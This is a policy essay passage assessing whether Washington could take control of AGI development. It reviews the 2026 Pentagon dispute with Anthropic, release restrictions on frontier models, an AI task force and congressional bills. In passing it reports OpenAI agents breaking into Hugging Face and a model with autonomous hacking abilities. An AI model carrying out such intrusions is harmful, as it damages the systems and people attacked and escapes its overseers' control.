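In February 2026 the government tried to force a frontier lab to change its terms. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept that language. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it didn't. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

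According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

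Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says the Pentagon applied the label because Anthropic could alter the model and its guardrails, and because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

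Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The first rulings were split, so in April the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who called the government's evidence "slim," struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

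On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

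The government can clearly hurt a lab. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Even before the ban, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. The power to frighten labs would make it easier for the government to assemble a nominally voluntary consortium.

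The government's actions against Anthropic don't show that it can run a lab. Hegseth wanted Claude without two restrictions, but the dispute led to an order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems within 180 days. Officials acquired no model and gained no say over what Anthropic trains or when, so the dispute brought neither IAPS condition closer to being met. In June 2026, the government likewise used export controls against Anthropic to withhold models, not to direct their development.

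The appeals court's reasoning helps explain why punishing a lab doesn't give the government control of it. Anthropic argued that it couldn't tamper with a model the Pentagon already had. The judges replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. A government that confiscated a model would have the same problem. Its copy would soon be out of date, and it would need the lab's cooperation or its own researchers to make the next one.

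It is unclear how much to infer from the lack of a DPA order. Hegseth may have doubted that an order would hold up in court, or he may not have needed one because other companies were willing to sell. If only one lab had AGI, the government would find it much harder to do without that lab.

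## Would a crisis or a leap in capability make Washington act in time?

People who expect The Project can accept that Washington was reluctant in 2025 and is badly equipped now, because they think neither fact will matter much once officials are frightened. Governments often ignore a threat for a long time and then respond suddenly, so what officials do while they feel safe is weak evidence of what they'll do in a crisis. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on this argument, called the wake-up reply.

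The wake-up reply can excuse any amount of inaction, because a defender can always say that officials haven't woken up yet. To test it, we need to know what should wake them. *Situational Awareness* names three main triggers: a terrifying demonstration of what AI can do, the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs, and growing agreement among scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner thinks finding spies is fairly likely to be a major factor in the end, because everyone in Congress would have a strong opinion about it.

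### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner's first precedent is Covid. He recalls that as the virus spread in early 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP.

This is good evidence that political will can change fast, but much weaker evidence about capacity, because spending money is easier than building a technical organisation. In 2020 the Treasury already knew how to send payments, whereas no agency has a frontier lab that lacks only funding.

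Operation Warp Speed, the part of the Covid response that did produce new technology, was a partnership between the government and drug companies to develop, make and distribute vaccines. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues for copying it in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Under his plan, officials would define the goal, set benchmarks, fund some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. But Laye doesn't propose that they control training or acquire the finished model, so even a successful Warp Speed for AI might fail both parts of the IAPS test.

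Laye also claims that the IAPS workshop showed a new Manhattan Project to be infeasible. This overstates the participants' conclusion, since they gave a government-led project of some kind about a one-in-three chance.

The atomic bomb is a better precedent because the government did build something. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which at first did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today, and Szilard thought official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941, about 28 months after the letter.

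Suppose the equivalent of Einstein's letter came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced an AI model with alarming hacking abilities. The same lag would end in August 2028, four months before Aschenbrenner's window closes. If the announcement was more like the British report, the nine-month lag would end in January 2027. We can't tell from a single historical case which comparison, if either, is right.

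Some differences make a takeover of AI harder. Europe was at war for nearly all of those 28 months. The physicists came to Washington because they needed its money, and Roosevelt didn't have to take the bomb away from anyone. The frontier labs get their money from investors and customers.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which officials use freely (Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2"). Gibbons finds the comparison helpful in one respect, as a warning about giving one person enormous power. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a lab can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, when people use it to attack infrastructure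 or make biological weapons.

If the danger begins with release, a frightened government can restrict release, which is far easier than taking over development. We should expect officials to try that first.

### An alarm that comes too late

Even if fear would eventually drive the government to take over AGI development, it might act too late. The first event alarming enough to make officials take control could be the arrival of AGI itself. By then, the methods, nearly-as-good models and large stocks of chips might be so widespread that seizing the leading system would give the government a lead of only a year or so.

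The wake-up reply works best if AI becomes able to carry out long tasks and do many ordinary jobs while still needing far more computing power to do AI research. Its economic effects would then alarm officials while they still had a few years to take control of the largest stocks of chips. They won't have those years if one system becomes capable of both ordinary jobs and AI research at about the same time. A system that can carry out long, difficult tasks may well be good at research too, so it would be unwise to count on a long gap between the two.

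Defenders can answer that officials needn't build anything, because they could offer the company that has AGI help with security in return for a say in its decisions, or threaten serious consequences if it refused. They could do this quietly, without a new law. It's hard to imagine the national security agencies knowing about such a system and leaving it alone.

This persuades me that the government would get involved, but it doesn't support the whole prediction. Officials who took over a finished model would not have controlled its development. They would meet the IAPS test only for later models, and only if they could start and stop work on those. Aschenbrenner also wants the government to step in a couple of years earlier, because he expects spies to have stolen the weights before a last-minute takeover.

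RAND, a research organisation, has simulated a version of this situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants had to advise the president and someone played the National Security Advisor. First they received intelligence that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

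Participants wanted to know whether the technical claims were true and stressed that the government needed the capacity to find out. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. These measures would do more to help private labs than to replace them.

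Participants disagreed on how drastic the response should be. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

Predd and colleagues included a Chinese AGI programme in their exercise, which is something Aschenbrenner expects to help push Washington into action. But the company in the scenario asked for help, which made partnership the easy choice. A company that refused to cooperate would have been a better test of whether officials would take over.

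### The alarms of 2026

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April. Aschenbrenner had listed an AI that can hack critical systems on its own as an example of a frightening demonstration, so the announcement was close to the kind of trigger he had in mind. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the announcement began the process that led to Trump's executive order on AI two months later.

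In that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June), Trump told agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

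Temporary access to a model under rules on use and confidentiality is much less than acquiring it. The order also ruled out using these provisions to require licenses for developing or releasing AI, so on paper it met neither IAPS condition. Just Security argued that Trump would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to impose such a requirement lawfully.

Trump also signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies in June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a plan to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies were to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. So the administration was pursuing the security Aschenbrenner wanted while planning to use technology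 that companies had built.

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the administration took a much stronger step by sending Anthropic an export-control directive covering two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive required Anthropic to block every foreign national, including people inside the United States and the company's own employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Access returned on 1 July.

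Fear of the models may not have been the main reason for the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not very alarmed and were continuing a feud with Anthropic that began over the military's use of Claude. If so, the directive is poor evidence for the wake-up reply.

However, two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been ready to stagger the release but had not expected the government to go as far as approving each customer and limiting the launch to about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July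 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. A grudge against Anthropic cannot explain this second intervention, so security concerns probably mattered too.

### What control over release gives the government

By July, Washington had gained considerable practical control over the release of frontier models. The Center for American Progress argues that Trump could now decide what standards models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use them. It describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued similarly in June that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary. Although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, it called its own cooperation voluntary.

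The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it confidential. A group of AI policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders didn't know, such as which models the framework covered. The framework could therefore give officials more power than the June order suggests.

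Nothing public shows that officials were deciding when a lab could start or stop training a model. They also had not acquired Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 to use as they saw fit. The government had gained control over release, but it met neither condition of the IAPS test.

That is a serious shortfall, because a lab can use a model without releasing it. An AI could automate research entirely on the lab's own computers, so a government that delayed its public launch might have no effect on that research.

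The June directive did go further in one way, by barring foreign nationals who worked at Anthropic from using the models. A long ban of this kind could seriously slow development, because so many frontier researchers are foreign citizens, but it would not let officials direct the work.

The interventions partly support the wake-up reply. The administration scrapped Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025, but 17 months later it was restricting the release of individual models. Its preference for leaving companies alone was less stable than it looked. But it responded to the alarm by restricting finished products, which it could do with a letter or a request, and it eased the restrictions within weeks. That is very little evidence of whether it could organise the building of AGI.

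### The autumn task force and the bills in Congress

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a different kind of alarm because the AI systems themselves carried out the attack. Even so, the Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of AI companies, which he called "morally binding". In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security agencies would become heavily involved.

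The task force's work is much more modest than its name suggests. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it held its first official meeting on 15 October. Members adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. They commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had clashed with Anthropic, is to build a system for labs to report hacks, breaches and other problems. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards.

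None of this gives officials control over training or possession of a model. The closest parallel in the history of the atomic bomb is Roosevelt's uranium committee, which first met in October 1939. The full effort began 26 months later. The same delay starting in October 2026 would end in December 2028, the last month of Aschenbrenner's window.

The alarms have not produced the agreement he expected, either. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2026) treated calls for central control as a feature of every major technological revolution. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Trump's position was unclear. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave America far behind China, according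 to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, giving a legal basis to the kind of control the administration had already used. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

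The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to giving the government control over development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If those limits included the power to stop a training run, the government might meet part of the first IAPS condition. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. The government would also need another way to acquire the models.
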